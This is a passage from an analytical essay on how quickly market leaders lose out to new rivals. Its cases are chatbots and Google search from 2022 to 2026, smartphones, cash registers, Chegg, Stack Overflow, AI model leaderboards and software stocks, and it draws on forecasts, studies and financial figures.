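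Journalists can bias the public toward early dates without intending to, through their choice of which forecasts to repeat. Suppose that ten analysts estimate when an incumbent will lose first place, that the true answer is ten years from now, and that their errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of three years. The earliest of the ten estimates will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, or 5.4 years from now. "Market leader finished within five years" makes a better headline than "market leader probably safe until the late 2030s", so the public will mostly hear the earliest estimate. People who rely on it will expect the change between four and five years too early, even though the analysts were unbiased.

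## Chatbots and web search, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within days, Paul Buchheit, the engineer who created Gmail, wrote on Twitter that Google might be only a year or two away from total disruption. He argued that Google earns most of its money from advertisements on its results pages, and that chatbots make those pages unnecessary by answering questions directly. Google could catch up in AI, he thought, but could not use it fully without ruining its own business. Google's managers were also worried and declared an internal "code red", according to Fortune (2025).

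Two years later Google still dominated web search. Gartner (2024), a technology research and advisory firm, had by then made a more precise forecast, predicting on 19 February 2024 that "traditional search engine volume" would drop 25 per cent by 2026 as people turned to chatbots. Its analyst Alan Antin called chatbots "substitute answer engines", so Gartner was forecasting substitution, though much less of it than Buchheit had.

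Some people immediately doubted Gartner's prediction that search engine traffic would drop 25 per cent by 2026. TheWrap's *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* pointed out that Microsoft's Bing had gained hardly any market share in 2023 despite its new chatbot. But when Barry Schwartz, who edits a news site for search marketers, polled his readers, only 20 per cent expected no change in search volume by 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Only 20% Of SEOs Think Search Volume Won't Change By 2026* (2024).

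Gartner's announcement did not define "traditional search engine volume", name a starting level, or specify whether "by 2026" meant the beginning or the end of the year. The answer depends heavily on the first of these omissions:

| What "search volume" could mean | Position in late 2026 | Did it drop 25 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| All Google queries | Growing at the fastest rate in five years | No |
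| Google queries that get no AI answer | AI summaries on about a fifth of results pages, plus an unknown number of queries in a chatbot-like mode | Probably not yet |
| Google's share, if ChatGPT counts as a search engine | 83 to 93 per cent of the two combined | No, but the highest estimate for ChatGPT comes fairly close |
| Google's search revenue | 12 to 19 per cent higher than a year earlier | No |
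| Visits from Google to other websites | Down by more than half at some publishers, total disputed | For some publishers |

### Google's queries and revenue

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said on 28 October 2026 that search queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years. Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks*, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) both reported this as a growth rate. Other writers reported it as a volume, as in the headline of Forrester (2026), *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*. A record volume would be less remarkable, because volume sets a record every year it grows. Pichai claimed that growth had sped up, whereas Gartner had expected search volume to fall by a quarter by 2026.

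Pichai ranked the growth rate without giving a figure, and Google has an interest in the claim. The claim is consistent with what the company had said a year earlier, when Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report* recorded growth in both total and commercial queries. A bigger difficulty is that the total may rise even if people bring fewer problems to Google. Pichai credits AI features for the growth, according to Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, and Google's AI Mode, a version of search that works like a chatbot, invites follow-up questions. If each follow-up counts as a query, a person who used to search once and read a web page may now produce four queries.

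Revenue is harder to inflate in this way. Google's revenue from search and related advertising grew year on year by 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*), 17 per cent in the second (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and 12 per cent in the third. Growth of 12 per cent would be unlikely if customers were leaving at the speed Gartner predicted, though higher prices can hide a loss of customers for a while. Prices explain only part of the third-quarter growth. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3, slower than 11%*, found in Alphabet's filing that people clicked on 8 per cent more ads and that each click cost advertisers 4 per cent more, which together give growth of 12 per cent (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.12).

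Google's search revenue growth has slowed, though. Revenue was $63.27 billion in the second quarter (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration*) and $63.35 billion in the third, almost unchanged. It rose 4 to 5 per cent between the same quarters of 2025.

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 per cent the day after the October results, from $324.89 to $283.82. *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the fall removed nearly $500 billion of market value. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, had told investors that "monetization in AI Mode is lower", meaning that a query there brings in less money than an ordinary search. The fund manager David Wagner, quoted by Huamani, said that investors worried about AI "need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating".

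Alphabet reported other bad news that day besides search. Total revenue came in slightly below analysts' expectations, and an $8.7 billion loss on investments in other companies cut profits. Alphabet had also spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in three months, which left its free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion. The fall in the share price therefore can't be read as the market's estimate of how chatbots will affect search.

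### ChatGPT as a fifth of Google

Five days after Alphabet's results, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, said in an interview that ChatGPT's volume of "search-like queries" was now roughly a fifth of Google's (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). This seems to support the forecast after all.

Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's*, noted that Fry gave no Google figure, no period and no region. Fry defined a search as anything that people would once have taken to a search engine, but according to Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, OpenAI counted only requests for which ChatGPT looks something up on the web. Each definition includes requests that the other leaves out. Somebody who asks ChatGPT what a word means would once have googled it, but OpenAI doesn't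 count the request because ChatGPT answers from memory. OpenAI does count the many prompts for which ChatGPT searches the web without being asked to.

Google's current search volume is also unclear. Google last published a total in January 2025, when it reported "over 5 trillion" searches a year, or 13.7 billion a day. If OpenAI divided its autumn 2026 figure by that number, it used an outdated total. If Google's volume has grown by 10 per cent a year since then, the true ratio would be about 17 per cent.

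Other estimates differ mostly because they count different things. In October 2024, Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro treated every prompt as a search. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT's Search Marketing Share vs Google* (2024) reproduces his figures. Ahrefs, which sells tools to search marketers, compared 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in July 2025 with Google's 13.7 billion searches, then estimated how many of those prompts resembled a search. Ehsan reports a lower figure from seoClarity, an Ahrefs competitor.

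| Estimate | What counts as a ChatGPT search | ChatGPT's volume as a share of Google's | Google's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishkin, October 2024 | Every prompt, without the apps | 5% | 95% |
| Ahrefs, July 2025 prompts | Every prompt | 18% | 85% |
| Ahrefs, February 2026 | Prompts that resemble searches | 12% | 89% |
| seoClarity | Its own estimate of searches | 7.5% | 93% |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Requests that set off a web search | 20% | 83% |

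The range of estimates is wider still. Ahrefs cites a study by OpenAI and Harvard of 1.5 million conversations, in which 24 per cent were purely searches for information and 51.6 per cent were requests to have something explained or decided. Multiplying the 18 per cent by these shares gives about 4 and 9 per cent.

The share reading would support Gartner only if chatbots had a third of Google's volume, which would leave Google with 75 per cent of the combined total. By OpenAI's number, ChatGPT is well over halfway there. Other independent chatbots add little. Perplexity, a start-up that built its product to replace Google, had close to a billion queries a month when Fortune profiled its chief executive, about a quarter of one per cent of Google's volume. But if the total is growing, Google's share can fall without Google losing any searches. If Google handles 100 queries and ChatGPT 20, the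 ratio doesn't show whether the 20 are searches that Google lost, questions that nobody would have typed into a search engine, or a mixture.

Any projected date for ChatGPT overtaking Google depends on the dates and definitions behind the estimates. If the odds grow at a constant rate, as in Fisher and Pry's model, a rise from 12 per cent in February 2026 to 20 per cent in November would bring the two level in spring 2029. But the prompts behind Ahrefs' estimate apparently date from July 2025. Using that date for the first estimate delays the crossing to about the beginning of 2031, and using OpenAI's definition for both estimates would move it again by an unknown amount.

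The two companies are much further apart in advertising revenue. Fry said that ChatGPT's advertising had reached an annual rate of more than $1 billion within 200 days. Google's search business takes in about $253 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. OpenAI therefore earns about 0.4 per cent of the advertising revenue, though by its own count it handles a fifth of the queries.

### What people did after they took up a chatbot

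Only records of individual users can show whether chatbots replace searches. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) used records from Comscore, which logs every page that a large panel of Americans opens on desktop computers. (An LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) From 1.18 million people in 2022 and 2023, they kept the 74,940 who browsed regularly. Of these, 2,041 took up a chatbot, defined as using one three weeks in a row.

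The study compared people who had started using chatbots with people who would start later, over the same weeks, because chatbot users differ from everyone else in too many ways for a direct comparison. Any change that affected both groups, such as a holiday, cancels out.

For about five months, people who used a chatbot every week searched the web as much as before. From about the twentieth week, their searches fell by an average of 21.7 per cent, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. The chatbots of that period often invented facts and mostly could not look anything up on the web, so the size of the decline is more surprising than the delay. Padilla and colleagues interpret the delay as the time people needed to learn what a chatbot was good for.

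Searches phrased as questions fell most. Searches for a particular site by name, such as typing "facebook" to get to Facebook, held steady, and so did the number of search ads that people saw. This helps explain how Google's revenue could grow while some users took their questions elsewhere, because many of the searches that advertisers pay for are of the kind that held steady.

Shi and colleagues followed the same kind of panel from October 2024 to July 2025, when ChatGPT could search the web. Their 1,008 households took up ChatGPT at different dates, and before that they made about 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo. The pattern had an extra stage this time:

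| Weeks since the household took up ChatGPT | Change in weekly searches |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | +8.8 |
| 4 to 19 | −5.7 |
| 20 to 30 | −13.8 |

The last figure is a drop of 39 per cent. The early rise may explain why *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that search increased briefly after people took up chatbots. Chatbots would therefore appear to help Google in a one-month study but hurt it in a seven-month one.

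Households that started using ChatGPT after 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened its web search to everyone, with or without an account, were making about 15 fewer searches a week by weeks 4 to 19. Earlier starters had hardly changed by that stage. Substitution seems to have sped up as the product improved, so the five-month delay of 2023 may no longer apply.

However, Shi and colleagues warn that part of the result may arise because people choose when to start using a chatbot. For example, someone who begins a job hunt will search more and may try ChatGPT in the same week. When the hunt ends, their searches fall, and the chatbot appears to have caused the drop.

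One study used OpenAI's February decision to open ChatGPT's web search to people without an account as an experiment. OpenAI chose the date, so households did not control when they got access. The study compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that used Google's chatbot, Gemini, and had never used ChatGPT. Over the next 25 weeks, the ChatGPT households held more conversations, but the estimated average change in their searches was 0.00 a week, with a margin of error of nearly four searches either way.

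This average combines two groups that behaved differently. Households that had searched relatively little before February made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a drop of 36 per cent. The estimate for heavier searchers was an increase, but it could easily be due to chance. Shi and colleagues suggest that the two groups search for different things. The lighter searchers more often went on to brand websites and online tools, such as homework calculators, and a chatbot can do some of what those sites do. The heavier searchers more often wanted social media, such as YouTube videos, which they can't watch in a chatbot's answer.

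The 36 per cent figure is somewhat doubtful. The lighter searchers had only about 0.11 more ChatGPT conversations a week, or one every nine weeks, so each extra conversation would have had to replace 34 searches. Their existing conversations may also have become more useful once ChatGPT could look things up, but that would hardly explain the whole gap. The Gemini households are also an imperfect comparison, since their own searching could have changed as Google's AI products improved.

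None of these studies measures the change in Google's total searches, but they allow a rough check on Gartner's forecast. The total fall equals the share of searches that chatbot users used to make, multiplied by the proportion they cut. If they cut 21.7 per cent, as in 2023, even universal adoption would not produce a 25 per cent fall. If they cut 39 per cent, a 25 per cent fall would require people who made 64 per cent of all searches to take up a chatbot. In the 2025 panel, at most 7.9 per cent of households opened ChatGPT in any month, and about 49 per cent searched on Google. Even if every ChatGPT household also used Google, had average search habits and had cut its searches by 39 per cent, the total would have fallen by only about 6 per cent. Chatbot use has grown a lot since, and the panel leaves out phones, so the figure for late 2026 is probably higher. By the middle of 2025, searchers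 had not adopted chatbots as quickly as Gartner's forecast required.

Gartner had changed its tone by then. Gartner (2026) surveyed 377 American consumers in June and July 2025 and found that only about a third thought chatbots were as effective as search engines for learning something new. Thirty-one per cent said that the AI summaries on results pages made them spend more time searching, and 16 per cent said less. Emma Mathison of Gartner said that marketers "cannot afford to think of AI as a replacement for traditional search". The announcement did not mention the earlier forecast of a 25 per cent fall in searches. A survey of 377 people about their own habits is weak evidence, and searches would still fall a lot if the third who rated chatbots as equally effective acted on that opinion. But the browsing records support the same conclusion.

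### Searches that Google answers itself

Gartner's forecast can also be defended on the ground that it covered only "traditional" search. Google now answers many queries with an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes and places above the links, and such a query is arguably no longer a traditional search. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and the Pew Research Center's own account both draw on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, and Pew found a summary on 18 per cent of their Google searches. UCLA Anderson Review puts the share at about a fifth of results pages.

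Let g be the growth in all Google queries since the forecast and a the share that now get an AI answer. The volume of queries without one, compared with early 2024, when hardly any had it, is then

(1 + g)(1 − a)

Gartner's forecast would be right at a share of 25 per cent if total queries had not grown, 32 per cent if they had grown by 10 per cent, and 37.5 per cent if they had grown by 20 per cent. A fifth is too little in every case, but it excludes queries made in AI Mode, whose number is uncertain. On this reading, the forecast could therefore come true soon, if it hasn't already. It would do so because Google replaced its old product, and a company planning for Google's decline would hardly have understood the forecast that way in 2024.

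Website owners care more about the visitors they get from search than about the number of queries, and those visits have changed much more. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a search result in 15 per cent of visits to results pages without an AI Overview. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they did so in 8 per cent of visits to pages with one, and clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1 per cent. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 per cent of searches with an Overview and 16 per cent of those without.

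Some of that difference would exist without the summaries. Google tends to place them on questions that a sentence or two can answer, and those questions already produced fewer clicks when the results were only links. Even if the summaries caused all of the difference, having them on 18 per cent of pages would reduce clicks from 15 to about 14 per hundred searches, a fall of 7 per cent. A 25 per cent fall would require summaries on about 62 per cent of pages.

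Some publishers have lost far more than that average. Business Insider's visits from search fell 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21 per cent of its staff. The travel blog The Planet D lost half its traffic in 2024, shortly after Google launched AI Overviews. Publishers that mostly answer questions lose the most, since AI Overviews appear on 57.9 per cent of queries phrased as questions. But Business Insider's figure starts seven months before ChatGPT was released, and Google's other changes to its rankings also affect traffic. Publishers may also have caused some of their own losses. PPC Land describes a study in which news sites that blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect pages, afterwards lost about 23 per cent of their visits compared with sites that had not yet blocked them. The study also found that news traffic fell after a delay,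 not as soon as ChatGPT or AI Overviews appeared.

Google disputes that clicks to websites have collapsed overall. Its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that the total was "relatively stable". This could be true even if every publisher's complaint is accurate, because more searches can make up for fewer clicks per search, and the remaining clicks may go to different sites. Outsiders cannot settle the question without Google's data.

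ChatGPT does not replace the lost visitors. In Shi and colleagues' panel, people went on to another website after 31.1 per cent of their Google queries and 5.4 per cent of their ChatGPT conversations. Over ten months, Google sent 31.5 million visits to other websites and ChatGPT sent 168,000, a ratio of 187 to 1. Ahrefs found a ratio of 190 to 1 using different data. The comparison is slightly unfair to ChatGPT because many of its conversations are about writing or programming and need no website. Sites funded by advertising do worst, since their share of ChatGPT's referrals is 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's.

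A newspaper that planned in 2024 for a 25 per cent loss of search traffic was better prepared than one that dismissed Gartner's forecast, even though the reason Gartner gave was mostly wrong. Newspapers lost search visitors largely because Google sent fewer people to their sites.

### How Google absorbed the chatbot

Google combined its results page with the new technology in steps, although Buchheit had assumed it would have to choose between them. It put AI Overviews above the links, then added AI Mode for people who wanted a conversation, and ran Gemini as a separate app. In July 2026 Pichai described AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless search experience". AI Mode had 75 million daily users by the third quarter of 2025, and its queries doubled during that quarter. The Gemini app reached a billion users a year later.

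As the incumbent, Google could get people to use AI answers much more easily than its rivals could. ChatGPT had to persuade people to try a new service, while AI Overviews reached people who searched as usual, including the inattentive users who kept whatever search engine they were given in the Bing experiment. People who would never have tried a chatbot were using something like one without choosing to, and had less reason to look for another.

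Searches have become longer. Clickstream data from the firm Datos show that queries of six to nine words are growing fastest, and AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary ones. UCLA Anderson Review infers that Google is winning back some of the questions people had begun taking to chatbots. This is plausible, but longer queries could also come from people who learned from ChatGPT to write in sentences and never stopped using Google. In Gartner's other survey of 2025, 18 per cent of the consumers who had changed their research habits because of AI said they used a chatbot to help write their Google searches.

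The AI technology Google absorbed is also spreading beyond requests for information. Semrush, another search-marketing firm, tracked more than ten million keywords through 2025. Requests for information made up 91.3 per cent of the keywords that produced an AI Overview in January, but only 57.1 per cent by October. The summaries were spreading to searches for particular websites and, presumably, to searches by people who wanted to buy something, where Google earns its money.

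In the game-theoretic model of disruption described earlier, an entrant's share rises until the incumbent responds, then levels off. Google responded within about two years, and its revenue has grown since. But ChatGPT's use is still rising, reaching 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, so the predicted levelling off hasn't happened. OpenAI's product may be better for some purposes, or both companies may be answering questions that people never used to ask a computer. The European Commission appears to consider ChatGPT a serious competitor. In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which brings extra duties under European law.

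Google also depends on the websites whose content its summaries use. Publishers could keep their pages out of AI answers only by disappearing from search results too, which few could accept. In June 2026 Britain's competition authority ordered Google to let them opt out of the AI features alone, and gave it up to nine months to comply. If enough good sites leave, the summaries will get worse, and Google may have to start paying publishers for the content it has relied on to compete with chatbots.

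Part of Buchheit's argument still holds because AI Mode earns less per query. A hypothetical example shows how query growth can speed up while revenue growth slows. Suppose Google handles 100 queries in one year, 5 of them in AI Mode, and earns $1 from an ordinary query and 50 cents from an AI Mode query. Its revenue is $97.50. The next year it handles 115 queries, 20 of them in AI Mode, and earns $105, so queries have grown by 15 per cent and revenue by less than 8. If all 115 queries moved to AI Mode at the same rates, revenue would be $57.50, 41 per cent less than in the first year, even though Google would have more users than ever.

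Whether that happens depends on how quickly Google learns to sell ads inside AI answers. Its early mobile ads also earned less than its desktop ads, which worried investors for several years, but total revenue kept growing. Forrester argues that all but one of the causes Google gives for the autumn slowdown are temporary. Revenue per query is therefore a better test of whether Buchheit was right but early than the number of queries, which could keep rising even if his prediction came true.

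## Markets in which leaders fell quickly

Google responded to ChatGPT by releasing its own AI search within about two years and has kept its lead. Other leaders that faced a better rival lost most of their market within three to six years. These cases are the strongest evidence against the argument that displacement is slower than people expect.

### Nokia and BlackBerry

Apple's iPhone went on sale in June 2007. The Finnish company Nokia then sold half of the world's smartphones, and Research In Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, sold a tenth. Phones running Google's Android software followed in late 2008, from Samsung and many other makers. Tables from the University of North Dakota for the years to 2011, and from Gartner (2014) for 2012 and 2013, give these shares of worldwide smartphone sales:

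| Year | Nokia | BlackBerry | Apple | Samsung | All Android phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 49.4% | 9.6% | 2.7% | – | – |
| 2008 | 43.7% | 16.6% | 8.2% | – | – |
| 2009 | 38.9% | 19.8% | 14.4% | 3.3% | – |
| 2010 | 34.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 8.0% | 22.7% |
| 2011 | 15.9% | 10.8% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 46.4% |
| 2012 | – | 5.0% | 19.1% | – | 66.4% |
| 2013 | – | 1.9% | 15.6% | – | 78.4% |

(A dash marks a share that the tables do not list. Most of Samsung's phones also count as Android phones.)

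Nokia lost first place in smartphone sales in 2011, four years after the iPhone's launch. The market was growing so fast that Nokia's rising sales largely hid its decline. It sold about 60 million smartphones in 2007 and 101 million in 2010, then 77 million in 2011. Android's share of sales rose from 23 to 78 per cent in three years. On a Fisher–Pry line, that means a rise from 10 to 90 per cent in about five years, half the time electric cars took in Norway.

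BlackBerry's market share doubled in the two years after the iPhone appeared, so a prediction in 2007 that Apple would finish BlackBerry by 2009 would have been badly wrong. But BlackBerry's 2009 sales did not mean it was safe. Its phone sales fell from a record of about 52 million in 2011 to 19 million in 2013.

Some experts expected leaders to fall more slowly than they did. In February 2010 the analyst Roberta Cozza of Gartner (2010) said that Symbian, the operating system on Nokia's phones, "had become uncompetitive in recent years", but that its share was still strong and could return to growth. Symbian ran on 46.9 per cent of the smartphones sold in 2009 and 4.2 per cent of those sold in 2012.

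Phones wear out or go out of fashion within a few years, so most owners had to choose again between 2008 and 2012. Apple and Google also attracted app developers, and Nokia owners could not get many of the apps their friends used. The speed of Nokia's fall depends on which market one measures. In 2011 Nokia still led the world market for mobile phones of all kinds, with a 23.8 per cent share, according to SlashGear's *Apple Top For Smartphones In 2011 But Android Extends OS Lead*.

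### Cash registers

Richard Foster's *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986) reports that machines with moving gears fell from about 90 per cent of American cash register sales in 1972 to 10 per cent in 1976, as shops switched to electronic ones. The change was this fast even though cash registers were expensive, were bought to last, and required staff training and repairs.

National Cash Register (NCR), the leading maker, knew that electronics were coming. According to the Old Calculator Museum's *NCR 18-2 Electronic Desktop Calculator*, NCR and many other American makers of mechanical calculators lacked the skills to design electronic ones, and in the summer of 1968 NCR began selling calculators that a Japanese company made for it. NCR had four years' warning from this neighbouring market but still could not save its main product.

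NCR did recover, though. It brought out its own electronic machines and, according to Reference for Business, introduced bar code scanning in 1974. A forecast that electronic registers would take over within five years was right, but it would have been wrong to conclude that NCR would disappear. Millions of mechanical registers also stayed on shop counters after sales shifted, because shops kept them until it paid to replace them.

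### Chegg

Chegg is an American company that sells students answers to homework questions for a monthly fee. Its shares reached $113 in February 2021, when many students were studying at home, and had fallen to about $30 when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 30 June 2026 they closed at $1.01, according to FinancialContent's *Chegg, Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:CHGG) Stock Quote* (2026). The shares had lost almost three-quarters of their value before ChatGPT's release, and they lost 97 per cent of the remainder afterwards.

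The earlier fall had other causes. In November 2021 Chegg's shares lost nearly half their value in a day, after the company reported that fewer students than expected had enrolled in courses. Revenue fell from $776 million in 2021 to $767 million in 2022.

In May 2023 Chegg's chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT was slowing the sign-up of new customers, and the shares again lost nearly half their value in a day. Revenue fell more slowly at first, by 7 per cent in 2023 and 14 per cent in 2024, to $618 million, and then steeply. In the second quarter of 2025 Chegg had 2.6 million subscribers, 40 per cent fewer than a year earlier. It reported revenue of $78 million for the third quarter of 2025, down 42 per cent in a year. In the third quarter of 2026 revenue was $46.5 million, about 65 per cent less than two years earlier.

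Chegg is the best-known case of a company that AI ruined, but even its business survived past the end of 2024. Investors who sold in May 2023 were right that it would decline, though they would have been wrong to expect it to disappear that quickly.

AI's role in Chegg's decline is clearer than in most cases, though much of the evidence comes from the company. EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) reports that Chegg blamed lower traffic to its website and students' use of free and paid AI services, and that Rosensweig said AI had "hit our business hard". Chegg, as a struggling company, had reason to blame a force outside its control, but its revenue from homework help and related services halved in a year, from $60.2 million to $30.0 million, while revenue from its separate job-skills and language courses fell by only 6 per cent. Poor management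 across the company would probably have hurt both businesses.

The two causes Chegg gives are also hard to separate. Part of its traffic came from Google, and in February 2025 Chegg sued Google, alleging that AI Overviews kept students on the results page. Some customers may have left without using a chatbot. Chegg was still in business in November 2026, and its quarterly loss had narrowed from $17.5 million to $4.7 million after deep cost cuts.

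### Stack Overflow

Programmers used to take a problem they could not solve to Stack Overflow, a free website where other programmers answer questions. Its database is public, so anybody can count the questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives these totals:

| Period | Questions | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (the busiest year) | 2,183,926 | |
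| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −39% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | |

Monthly questions peaked at 207,204 in March 2014 and had fallen to 1,442 by July 2026. Moderators and users have deleted more of the old questions than of the new ones, so the real decline is slightly steeper.

The site was shrinking long before ChatGPT. The number of questions asked each year fell by about 8 per cent annually between 2016 and 2022. At that rate, people would have asked about 1,045,000 questions in 2025, almost ten times the actual number. Starting from 2020, when the pandemic briefly raised the total, gives a steeper decline of 15 per cent a year and a projection of about 817,000, still more than seven times the actual number. The earlier decline explains only a small part of the fall after 2022.

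Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow by comparing the site with four similar ones that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users could not easily reach ChatGPT, and two were for university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT then handled poorly. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to these sites. Weekly posts dropped from about 60,000 to 40,000, roughly as much as they had fallen in the previous three years. The researchers think the true effect was larger, since ChatGPT probably took some questions from the other sites too.

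Their method cannot remove the effect of causes specific to Stack Overflow, such as the hostile moderation that new users had complained about for years. Poleg (2026), in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, points to a 2023 strike by the site's volunteer moderators and to changes in its rules on AI, and concludes that the fall after 2022 "cannot be attributed to generative AI alone". *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) describes another study, which found that questions and answers both declined in communities dominated by Stack Overflow after a ban on AI-written answers.

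These causes probably mattered in 2023, but they don't explain the later years well. The strike ended in August 2023, and the decline got steeper in each of the next two years. A plausible explanation is that departures led to more departures. People post questions where they expect good answers, and experts visit sites with interesting questions, so each person who leaves makes the site worse for the rest. This is the collapse described in the earlier model of network effects, except that a chatbot is useful without other users, so a programmer could switch without waiting for colleagues.

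The remaining questions are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used an AI system to sort questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 per cent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent. But the number of advanced questions also fell, so their larger share doesn't mean that experts stayed. Applying those shares to an average month of 2022 and to December 2025, when people asked 3,314 questions, suggests that basic questions fell by more than 99 per cent and advanced ones by about 89 per cent.

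The figures do not measure how many people read the old answers or how the company behind the site is doing. Prosus, a Dutch investment group, bought Stack Overflow for $1.8 billion in 2021. By March 2022 more than 1,000 companies were paying for a private version for their own staff, and annual revenue from that product had grown by 61 per cent to $42 million, according to The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company*. Prosus then wrote off $246 million of the purchase price, mainly because of market conditions and rising interest rates, so chatbots had little to do with that loss. It later wrote off another $560 million.

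### Changes of leader among AI models

AI companies appear to lose the lead more often than any others. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes an industry whose leaders change every few months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure, combines the results of more than 50 tests of language models into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models then held it in turn through June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks.

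The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but many of the new leaders were OpenAI models that beat older OpenAI models. Counting companies in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models gives a calmer picture:

| Date | New leading company | Model | Days until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 |
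| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | |

OpenAI also led at the start of 2025, so Google was ahead for only 39 of the 524 days before Claude Fable 5 came out. The lead has changed hands faster since then. OpenAI retook it with GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI again with Claude Fable 5.2.

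Many of these leads are too small to matter to users. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new leader, and some of the differences fall within the margin of error. The order can also change when Epoch AI recalculates old scores. In one version of the index Claude Fable 5 is slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and in another it is slightly behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a different test, in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. In March 2026 Anthropic was first with 1,503 points and OpenAI fourth with 1,481. A gap of 22 points means people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's 53 times in 100.

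Open-weight models, which anyone can download for free and run, also follow closely. They have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on.

ChatGPT has had more users than any rival chatbot since 2022, through every change at the top of the index. Chatbot use seems to depend more on habit and on what comes installed on a phone than on small differences in test scores.

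Companies that pay for AI models have changed suppliers quickly. The best-known estimates come from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so has an interest in the result. It estimated that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent and Google's from 7 to 21. If this is even roughly right, OpenAI lost first place with business customers in about two years. Companies can often switch models by changing a few lines of code and testing the result, and they pay by the amount they use.

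### The fall in business-software shares

In early 2026 investors began to fear that AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves, would replace the subscription software that companies use. The sharp one-day fall in IBM's share price in February was part of the same episode.

A company's share price can fall sharply while its sales grow, as happened at Figma, which sells design software. Fortune (2026) reported in February that its shares had dropped by more than 80 per cent, from above $140 soon after the company went public in 2025 to about $23. Yet revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 40 per cent higher than a year earlier, and growth had sped up. Figma's net dollar retention was 136 per cent, meaning that a group of customers who had paid $100 a year earlier were now paying $136, after subtracting those who had left.

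The 80 per cent fall in Figma's share price is a poor measure of the fear of AI, because it counts from a high reached after the price soared in the first days of trading. The fall was about 30 per cent from the $33 at which Figma sold its shares to the public. Figma's sales figures are an equally poor measure of its safety, because customers on yearly contracts can't leave at once, and net retention leaves out the new customers a company fails to win.

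A falling share price also does not have to mean that investors expect a quick end. A simple formula for the value of a company whose profit grows steadily is

value = yearly profit / (r + h − g)

where r is the return investors demand, g is the growth rate of profit and h is the hazard rate, here the chance each year that the company loses its business entirely. If r is 10 per cent, g is 4 per cent and there is no such risk, the company is worth 16.7 times its yearly profit. If investors come to believe that h is 6 per cent, it is worth 8.3 times, half as much. But at that rate the chance that the company loses its business within three years is only 17 per cent, and it has a better than even chance of surviving ten. Slower growth without any risk of collapse could halve the price as well. Newspaper readers who take a halved share price as a forecast of imminent replacement are reading in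 a date that the price doesn't contain.

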